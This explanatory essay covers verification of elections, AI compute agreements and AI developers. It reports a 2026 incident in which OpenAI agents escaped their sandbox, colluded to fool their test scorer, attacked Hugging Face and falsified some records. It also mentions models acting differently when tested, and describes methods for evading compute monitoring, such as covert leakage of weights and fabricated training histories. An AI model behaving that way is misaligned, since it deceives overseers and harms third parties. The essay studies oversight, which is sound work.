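When the authorities' checker reports no fraud, the doubter's estimate of the probability of fraud barely changes, even though he almost never raises a false alarm. The same report from the losing party's checker lowers her estimate a lot, because his bias gave him every reason to find fraud. If both report no fraud, her estimate falls to about 5%, and nearly all of that reassurance comes from the losing party's checker. His bias also makes an accusation from him weak evidence for the winner's supporters, who would give far more weight to one from the authorities' checker.

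Some evidence suggests that citizens may trust a result because others vouch for it. Katherine Clayton and Robb Willer found in *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections* (2023) that Republican voters became more confident in elections after seeing Republican politicians affirm that the 2020 election was legitimate. But the study tested endorsements from politicians, not from people who had checked the result.

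The closest thing to a real test took place in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2021. Joe Biden had won the county by about 45,000 votes, and the Republicans who controlled the state senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a company whose head had spread claims that the election was stolen, to count the county's 2.1 million ballots by hand. The count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer.

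The table implies that this should have convinced many doubters, but in Monmouth University's national polls, the share of Americans who thought that Biden had won through fraud stayed at about three in ten from late 2020 until 2023. National polls are an imprecise measure of the effect of a count in one county, and many people probably never heard the result. The company also gave people reasons to disregard the result, because its report listed thousands of supposedly suspicious ballots alongside the totals. Trump presented these ballots as proof of fraud. Election officials rebutted the claims, but readers who wanted to keep their doubts could still do so.

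The table classes each report as clean or not, but a party's checkers can avoid giving a clean one. They can confirm the total and still question everything around it without losing support on their own side. The remedy is to settle the terms before anyone knows who has lost. Each party would name its checker, and they would all agree on the data needed, the program to run and what result would count as a failure. Afterwards each checker would have to publish a pass or a fail under their own name. Parties that have accepted a test beforehand will find its result harder to dismiss, and the same rule stops the winner from ignoring a failure.

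A cryptographic proof suits such an agreement better than a hand count does, because nobody has to interpret a badly marked ballot, and a party that claims the proof is false can show the exact step that fails. Cortier's comparison of the researchers to virtual polling-station officials also supports involving the parties, since they nominate some of the officials in French paper elections. To involve them, the ministry would have to give the encrypted ballots to each party that asked, and the parties would have to acquire some technical skill, though Cortier thinks each may not need its own computer scientist.

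If one party's checker reports a failure and the other's doesn't, most citizens can't judge which is right and will probably side with their own party. A court could settle a dispute over the count by having the proof rerun in front of both parties, but it could not settle one over whether voters' phones had encrypted the right names.

The evidence is weakest for the case that cryptographic verification depends on, in which a losing voter hears from her own party's expert that a proof she can't follow is valid. The American experiments on audits used paper ballots, which respondents could picture, and the Estonian surveys measured trust in a whole voting system, so neither shows how she would react. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by giving people the same report of a successful check and randomly varying whether the checker came from the government, a university, their own party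 or its rival. Running the experiment in the week after a real election, among voters whose side had just lost, would be better still.

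## Checking AI chips and computing

Voters can look up their own ballots, but nobody outside a data centre can look up what its computers worked on, so a public rule on AI computing would depend entirely on other people's checks. Researchers have been designing such checks since 2023, mostly for agreements between governments that distrust each other. Many of the designs rely on small random samples, and the detection formula applies to them as it does to ballots.

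The proposed rules mainly concern training, the process that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to users. A government might require developers to test a powerful model before releasing it, or rival governments might agree not to train models above a certain size. Both rules depend on knowing which large training runs take place. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define a large-scale activity as one that uses thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They exclude smaller activities, partly because checks based on sampling and estimates may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

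Their scheme starts with declarations. Companies that own or use many chips would report confidentially which chips they have and what they did with them. Checkers would then have to confirm three things about the computing:

- The list of chips is complete.
- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. In Victoria, a cheat's best strategy was to attack the stage with the lowest checking rate. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that, with AI, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the least effective check catches it.

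### Inspecting chips at random

Yonadav Shavit proposed the basic method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and the owner keeps records of every training run. An inspector later picks a chip at random, retrieves its snapshots and asks the owner to show which declared run they came from. A snapshot that doesn't match any declared run suggests that the owner hid one.

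Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each random inspection has a 5% chance of checking one of those chips, so 59 inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Share of 100,000 declared chips | Inspections needed for 95% | Chance of discovery with 59 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 | 95% |
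| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 6% |

Shavit calculated that 60 samples a year would be enough to catch the training of a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, or weights, among 100,000 chips. The formula gives almost exactly the same number for a run that occupies 5% of those chips. The number grows as states buy more chips. A run on 5,000 chips occupies only 0.5% of a stock of a million, and finding it takes 598 inspections.

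The snapshots let an inspector see what a chip did before he arrived. Without them, if the forbidden run used 5% of the chips for one month of the year, a visit to a random chip on a random day would have a 0.4% chance of catching it, and inspectors would need about 720 visits instead of 59.

Inspectors also need to visit many sites, even though they need to test only a small number of chips. Suppose the 100,000 chips are split equally among 20 data centres, and the forbidden run fills one of them. If inspectors test 60 chips, 20 at each of three centres, they have only a 15% chance of visiting the right one. If they instead drew 59 chips at random from the whole list, they would visit 19 of the 20 centres on average.

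These numbers assume that an inspector who draws a chip used in a violation will recognise it. If he recognises only half of such chips, he needs 119 inspections instead of 59. The share he recognises depends on how well the chips resist tampering, because the owner has them to himself for most of the year and could try to switch off or falsify the snapshots. Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about today's chips, noting that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020 and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after sale, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

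For this reason, much of the recent work relies on separate devices that checkers attach to the outside of the machines.

### Sampling the traffic

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and devices on the cables between them could record it. According to Baker and colleagues, a single recording device could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a random sample. Checkers would then have to compare the sample with the work that the owner declared, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. The most revealing traffic, between individual chips, is also the hardest to reach, because it runs through proprietary connections that manufacturers would have to redesign.

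*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding both problems by monitoring only the data that enters or leaves the data centre. A device on every external cable would hash the contents of all traffic and send the hashes to the checker, while the owner keeps the data. Later the checker picks some hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and reports whether the results agree. Since the checker already holds the hashes, the owner can't rewrite the records after learning which ones will be tested.

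If the owner has misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic there was. Catching a smuggled model can take far more challenges, because a finished model is tiny compared with the traffic around it. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry about 32,000 terabytes in a month. If someone smuggled out a one-terabyte model in that traffic, checkers would need about 97,000 random challenges for a 95% chance of hitting part of it.

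The owner of AI chips can slowly leak data without misreporting any work. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and identical chips can produce slightly different numbers, so a checker who repeats the work has to tolerate small differences. The owner can hide messages in these differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would be 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. This is their worst case, in which every chip is busy and the owner controls all the output. More random challenges would not help, because every record would pass.

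Making the chips give exactly the same answer every time would help, because checkers could then reject any difference. Cankaya and colleagues report that this already works under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in 2026 that extends it to a leading model. They consider the remaining hidden channels much less serious. For example, an owner could fake equipment failures and encode a message by choosing when each answer breaks off. At the usual failure rate, this would carry about a kilobit a day, so smuggling out a model would take millions of years.

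Even a perfect device at the boundary would only make the results of a forbidden training run hard to remove. It would not prevent the run, and a government that controls the building could use the model inside it.

Another option is to limit the traffic rather than sample it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Users' questions and the model's answers are short enough to get through. Training a large model across many groups would be impractical because the chips would have to exchange gradients, which are huge lists of corrections to the weights, over the slow connections. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider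 this one of the more promising methods.

### Re-running random segments

Developers normally save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. To test a declared run, a checker randomly picks two consecutive checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training with the declared code and data. If the result is close to the later checkpoint, that segment passes.

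Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the owner has invented 5% of them. As with chips, re-running 59 random segments has a 95% chance of exposing the deception, and it takes only 0.59% of the original computing. The checker can therefore use a much smaller machine than the owner needs for the full run. Saving checkpoints more often means each test takes even less computing, but it requires more storage.

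Checking random segments works well against an owner who invents many segments, but much worse against one who falsifies only one. He could hide a model by training two separately and presenting their records as one continuous run. The records would be false only at the join, and 59 random segments have a 0.59% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running a test that needs little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, in addition to the computationally heavy test on a few.

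An owner might also construct a false training history that passes when someone reruns the training, for example by choosing examples that push the weights towards values he already has. To make this harder, the rules could require the starting point and the order of examples to be random and outside his control. The checker can also test whether each checkpoint shows memorization of the examples most recently used to train it, as a real one would.

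Baker and colleagues report that experiments support some of these defences, but that few experiments have been done. The random-order requirement also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own examples as it goes along. This is a serious gap because developers use such training widely. The defences stop only the tricks that researchers have thought of, and no one has proved that there are no others.

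### Accounting for every chip-hour

A re-run can confirm that a declared job took place, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else. Checkers would therefore add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done.

Suppose an owner runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. To convert the declared calculations into chip-hours, the checker has to know how efficiently the chips worked. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's peak speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. If the owner claims that the chips ran at 40% but they really reached 50%, the declared work needed only 8 million chip-hours. That leaves 2 million for other work, equivalent to 2,000 chips running the whole time.

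The checker can close this gap by assuming 50% efficiency for everybody. But an honest owner whose chips ran at 40% could not then account for a fifth of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that checkers could help such owners reach the assumed efficiency, which would also lower their electricity bills.

A checker can also measure electricity use, because chips secretly working on a second job will probably draw more power than the declared job requires, or draw it in a different pattern. The checker puts a meter on each server and estimates how many calculations the energy could have powered. The estimate is rough, because the energy needed for a calculation also depends on the type of arithmetic, the use of memory, the cooling and the chip's speed. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw its chips slow down and speed up by 1% to 2% with the time of day while training Llama 3.

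The margin of error determines how large a run a state can hide. If checkers can account for a state's computing only to within 5% and it has 100,000 chips, it could use 5,000 of them for something forbidden without standing out. That counts as large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition. With a million chips, it could hide 50,000. Reading the meters more often won't remove the error if the assumptions about efficiency are wrong.

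*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an online proposal, describes a blunter approach, which is to leave AI chips little spare capacity for secret training. Owners would have to prove either that more than 95% of their computing went to approved work or that the chips' memory was full of approved data. Another measure would wipe the memory every few minutes, before anyone could copy out a newly trained model. The proposal estimates that developers would need at least a year to work around any of these measures, but this is a guess that assumes AI doesn't speed up their research.

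### Chips that are not on the list

The checks described so far cover only declared chips. If a state declares 100,000 chips and hides another 5,000 in a tunnel, inspectors could test every chip on the list and still miss the hidden ones, because the list doesn't include them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a cheat has kept his chips off the list that checkers use. If the chips are on the list, 59 inspections will miss a run that uses 5% of the listed chips one time in 20. The overall chance of missing the run is 24%. If ten separate teams each inspect 59 chips, it falls only to 20%, because they all work from the same incomplete list.

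A better list comes from someone other than the owner. Because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners that would track each chip as it changes hands. Inspectors would draw serial numbers from this directory and ask the registered owners to show them the chips. If factories have delivered 105,000 chips to a state that declares 100,000, the 5,000 undeclared chips make up 4.8% of the directory, and 62 draws have a 95% chance of including one that the owner can't produce.

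Honest owners lose chips too. If 1% have broken, been sold on or vanished from the paperwork, 59 draws will include at least one of them 45% of the time. Inspectors would need to know the rate of ordinary losses, much as election officials need to know how often voters complain by mistake. Chips sold before the directory existed are even harder to account for. Shavit acknowledged that inspectors can't locate some of the older ones, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped almost four million data-centre chips in 2023. Old chips become less useful as newer ones appear, so the problem shrinks with time if the directory starts early.

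Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. They also describe a remote location test in which servers around the world send a chip a question and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

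A state that makes its own chips could keep some out of the directory from the beginning. For such cases the researchers would rely on people to report secret projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. If the organisers let only 20 people know its real purpose, the chance would fall to 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because people who live under the same police force don't make such decisions independently. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and the checkers, so that a meeting doesn't mark anyone as an informer. They also warn that AI could reduce the number of staff, leaving fewer possible informers.

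An agreement could also let inspectors visit sites that are not on any list. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member state, and the state may not refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that no member has ever used this right. He also shows that some computing is too small to be listed. About half of the technical improvements behind two well-known models came from work on fewer than eight leading chips or their equivalent, and he knows of no method that could reliably find all groups of chips of that size. This gap would undermine a ban on research but not a limit on large training runs.

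### Who could be a checker

Shavit estimated that his system would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has about 280. So one international agency could do the work, but the number of inspectors is not much evidence about whether a rival state would believe the agency's findings.

Inspectors need physical access to the data centres, which only the owner or the owner's government can grant, and people who can recognise a doctored chip. To re-run training, they also need a trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides accept as secure. Few organisations have all the skills apart from some governments and the leading AI companies, which are the ones under inspection.

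The equipment is the hardest part, because each side has a reason to sabotage it. A checker could build a spying device into a power meter, and an owner could replace the meter with one that always shows a reassuring number. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use identical, simple devices with published designs, which the two sides might develop together. The owner would scan the devices and take a random sample apart before letting them in. The checker would seal them so that any tampering leaves a mark, and would later inspect a random sample of the seals.

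The same logic governs the trusted cluster. The checker supplies and runs the computers, so he knows that the owner hasn't rigged the test. The owner controls the building, searches people as they leave and limits what comes out to very little, ideally just a pass or a fail, so his secrets stay inside. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". It is especially hard because an exact re-run may need the same type of chip that the owner uses, and a chip from the owner's own country might contain a hidden flaw. Software can imitate that chip, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original run.

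Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid processors that both sides must trust. In their design, the owner and the checker each trust only their own electronics and the physics of light. A passive piece of glass splits the light in a cable and gives each side its own copy of the signal. The owner can see that only hashes leave the building, and both sides hold the same hashes in case they later disagree. The device also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, and neither side should be able to choose them. So each side seals a random number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose honestly.

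This arrangement also makes a failed check easier to prove than in an election, where a voter can't show how she voted. The owner of a data centre has to produce data that match a hash both sides recorded, and failing to do so is evidence against him. If he refuses, Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A third country still can't examine the secret data, so it has to rely on what the checkers report.

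How many checkers are needed depends on who distrusts whom. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training. A hundred inspectors from an American agency would do little to reassure China about American data centres, however carefully they worked. One Chinese team would do far more if it could draw its own sample from a list it trusts, use equipment it has vetted and publish its verdict. A clean report from that team would be credible because the team has a motive to find violations, as the losing party's checker does in an election. Two rival states therefore need at least two checkers, one for each side, or a single body that both accept.

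Both arrangements have precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear weapons directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of its members. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to catch Chinese violations and on China to catch American ones, since each has a strong reason to expose the other. That reasoning fails if both rivals would rather keep a violation quiet, for example to save the agreement. A country that fears this needs its own checker, or a seat in an international body whose members can publish a dissent. A citizen who trusts neither government has a similar need, but none of these proposals lets her check for herself or appoint a checker.

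### What exists now

No international agreement yet limits large training runs, so nobody has tried these checks on a state with something to hide. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Baker and colleagues say much the same of whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need little new technology, though their effectiveness is unclear.

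The technical checks are much further away. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. They make a partial exception for one version of a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Cankaya and colleagues have a detailed design for a device that cleans network traffic, but have tested it only as a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built similar devices that can keep up with such a connection, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team's wages for a few months.

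Baker and colleagues want companies to volunteer for pilot schemes and specialists to try to defeat the equipment. A pilot could include planted violations, like the rigged voting machines in Ann Arbor. It would give the first evidence of how often inspectors recognise a chip involved in a violation when they select one. The figure of 59 inspections was calculated as if they always do.

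## Checking AI models and their developers

Checks on chips can show how large a training run was and whether it followed the declared recipe, but not what the finished model will do, such as whether it would deceive its users. Finding that out requires testing the model and studying how it behaved during training. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, so outside checkers, whom the industry calls evaluators, assessors or auditors, depend on it for access. Cryptography can do a small part of their work.

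### What a proof can settle

Suppose a developer publishes good test results for a model and then sells access to it. A customer may wonder whether the model answering her questions is the one that was tested. The developer can publish a hash of the weights before the tests and then prove that each answer came from weights with that hash.

One way to prove this is with a secure processor, which runs a program in a sealed area and signs a statement of what it ran. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. The developer supplies the weights, the checker supplies the questions, and neither has to show them to the other. The questions need to stay secret because a developer who had seen them could train the model to answer them. The result is only as reliable as the processor, so the weaknesses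 Baker and colleagues list in Intel's and AMD's secure hardware matter here too.

The other way is a zero-knowledge proof, like the one that verifies an election total. The developer proves that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given question, without revealing the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take more than ten days. The leading models are much larger, and many tests now let a model work for hours on one task.

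Outsiders can sometimes spot a swapped model without the developer's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial offerings of Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven offerings gave a measurably different distribution of answers. The providers may only have compressed the models to save money, but customers who relied on tests of the original were using a different version. The method needs the original weights for comparison, and the developers of most leading models keep those weights secret.

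All these methods show that a particular model gave particular answers. Whether those answers show that the model is safe is a matter of judgement, and random sampling helps less here than it does in an election. Suppose a checker puts a model through 300 situations in which it could deceive its operators, and it never does. She can be 95% sure that it would do so in fewer than 1% of such situations. If customers then put it in a million of them, it could still deceive its operators nearly 10,000 times. Election fraud too small for a sample to catch is usually too small to change who wins, but a single AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does serious harm.

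Her 300 situations would also have to be a random sample of the ones the model will meet, and nobody has a list of those to draw from. The model may even detect that it is being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026) mentions earlier research in which models behaved differently when they detected a test. Such a model is like a voting machine that can tell a test ballot from a real one. Checkers therefore need records of what the model did when nothing suggested a test, and only the developer has those.

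### Two reports on one breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a joint account the same day. Forlini (2026) compared the two accounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and reported that OpenAI had asked for the outside review and set the dates it covered.

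OpenAI had its own staff and records. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of their work before the findings. They took no payment, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done, and let OpenAI remove non-public information before publication. They did not see OpenAI's report in advance, so they could not confirm anything in it.

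| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Investigators | OpenAI's staff, with outside advisers | three researchers, six days on site |
| Main period | included the weeks before the breach | 7 to 13 July |
| Left out | nearly all of the models' own reasoning | earlier incidents in training, the damage to OpenAI's systems, the planned repairs |
| Main findings | an unreleased research model drove the attack, and there had been warning signs weeks earlier | about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |

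The two accounts are consistent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what the company found in its own systems, including that the agents had gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues explained the agents' motives. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and began working together to fool the program that scored their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but joined in to help the others.

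A test of one agent at a time could hardly have revealed this. The day after OpenAI launched the experiments, it released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by AI models, had assessed Sol for the release, looking at strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Even a thorough assessment of that kind is little help in predicting what hundreds of agents will do once they can talk to one another.

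The outsiders' access limits their findings. Three people worked for six days, so reading every message on the board themselves would have left them about seven seconds for each, assuming eight-hour days. They left much of the reading to AI agents instead, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the team, as writing that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team also relied on OpenAI to raise their usage limits so that they could process so much data.

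About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though all the falsification the team saw was minor. At least a fifth of the agents the team studied had shown clear interest in altering their own records. A separate system, out of the agents' reach, would help by recording each action and immediately publishing a hash of the record.

The team also studied only agents that had used the message board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. It therefore could not have sampled an agent that misbehaved alone. Some of the samples were small. The team followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine (30%) had taken on work handed down from one leading agent, but with so few cases the true share could be between about 15% and 49%.

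METR had already described what a full investigation would require, which according to The Decoder includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a search of the training data. The joint report did not claim to have done all that. It said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it noted. This lets readers who can't see the evidence judge how much weight to put on the findings.

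### One contractor, several developers

Irregular is a security company that tests the hacking skills of AI models for their developers. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named it, under its earlier name Pattern Labs, as an outside tester of its o3 model. In 2026 Meta and Google each traced an intrusion by one of their models to tests involving Irregular. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also had incidents involving Irregular and the British government's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI described as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

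Meta and Google train their models separately, so two intrusions would normally be separate evidence about two models. If both happened in one contractor's tests, the contractor may be the common cause, because a weakness in how it sets up its tests could affect every developer that hires it.

This doesn't prove that Irregular was at fault. A company that runs most of the industry's hacking tests will be involved in most of the accidents. If it ran 80% of the tests, and they were as risky as everyone else's, two accidents chosen at random would both involve it 64% of the time. To find out whether Irregular's tests are riskier, somebody would have to know how many tests each contractor runs and how often they go wrong, and developers have no duty to publish either number.

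The concentration is a problem in any case. Developers hire outside testers to find faults their own staff would miss. If they all hire the same tester, they share its blind spots, and each client sees only its own accident. Irregular also depends on its clients for work, as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories. Developers could have a second contractor repeat a random share of the tests, and they could report accidents to a body that sees all of them.

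### Inside the developers

Until 2026, outside checkers mostly tested models shortly before release. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, pledged to give outside checkers lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, promised the same.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted information.

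METR had already done something similar from outside when it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and published its own review (METR, 2026). For another Anthropic report, METR received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers who can't see a redacted passage learn a good deal from a checker who has read it and says whether it changes the conclusion.

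OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

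Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This exception is large because an internal-only model was the main driver of the July breach. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report.

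Apollo's terms restrict what its team may learn from OpenAI staff. OpenAI selects whom the team may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule exposes employees who come forward. The routine private meetings that Baker and colleagues proposed for treaties would avoid this problem. Apollo also can't publish what it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

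Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This fairly describes a pilot, which is not what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and notes that OpenAI now presents them as meeting a different, weaker commitment.

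The table includes the two government institutes, which mostly test models before release. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Checker | Where its money comes from | Developers that have given it access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | OpenAI, among others | its own reports, and findings in developers' documents |
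| CAISI | American government | OpenAI, among others | its own reports, and findings in developers' documents |
| METR | funding commitments, about $71 million in six months | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | its own findings at Anthropic, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | grants, and a monitoring product | OpenAI | two reports, with redactions |
| Redwood Research | grants | OpenAI, jointly with METR | joint report, with redactions |
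| Irregular | fees from developers, and investors | OpenAI, Meta, Google | mostly through its clients |
| Transluce | its own funds, with computing paid for by OpenAI | OpenAI | results on released models only |
| Goodfire | investors and commercial work | OpenAI | lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI |
| SecureBio | nonprofit funding | Anthropic | only with Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | more limited rights than METR's |

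METR itself reported the amount it raised. This funding helps explain why METR can refuse payment from the companies it examines, which few organisations in the table can afford to do.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses

AI developers have given up much less control over their checkers than the Gujarat factories had to under the new rules. The table covers three of the private arrangements and the one public power that already applies to the largest models.

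| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can end it | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | the public, with narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves its staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI, by refusing further access | a board committee in full, the public in part |
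| Experts under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty's position is awkward by that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work and has run a joint business group with Faculty's parent company, Accenture, since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.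 Anthropic says the standards for funding and reporting are not settled.

An evaluator with no stake in an AI company still depends on that company for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it examines, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant in that position would have to step aside.

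The social ties matter more for questions of judgement than for facts such as the number of agents that joined an attack, because friends who have talked about AI risk for years are likely to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Gyges's point about authority applies to every private arrangement in the table. METR can publish bad news, but Anthropic could decline to renew the agreement and lose only some of its reputation. METR's absence would still warn the public, but people would not know what it had been about to find.

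Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can require access to the model, including its source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The developer can't choose or dismiss these experts, which is the main improvement on the private arrangements. The Commission tests a model only when other information is insufficient or when it suspects a serious risk. Because the Commission must protect trade secrets, citizens may learn its decision but little of the evidence.

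Illinois lawmakers took up audits of AI developers in SB 315. Requiring an audit prevents a developer from doing without a checker, but the requirement alone changes little if the developer still picks and pays the auditor. The law in Gujarat had required audits too. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. The state would then decide who may act as a checker, though developers might choose the most lenient of the approved bodies. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help the public find out whether an auditor had done bad work before, which is one of the conditions for delegating a check to somebody else.

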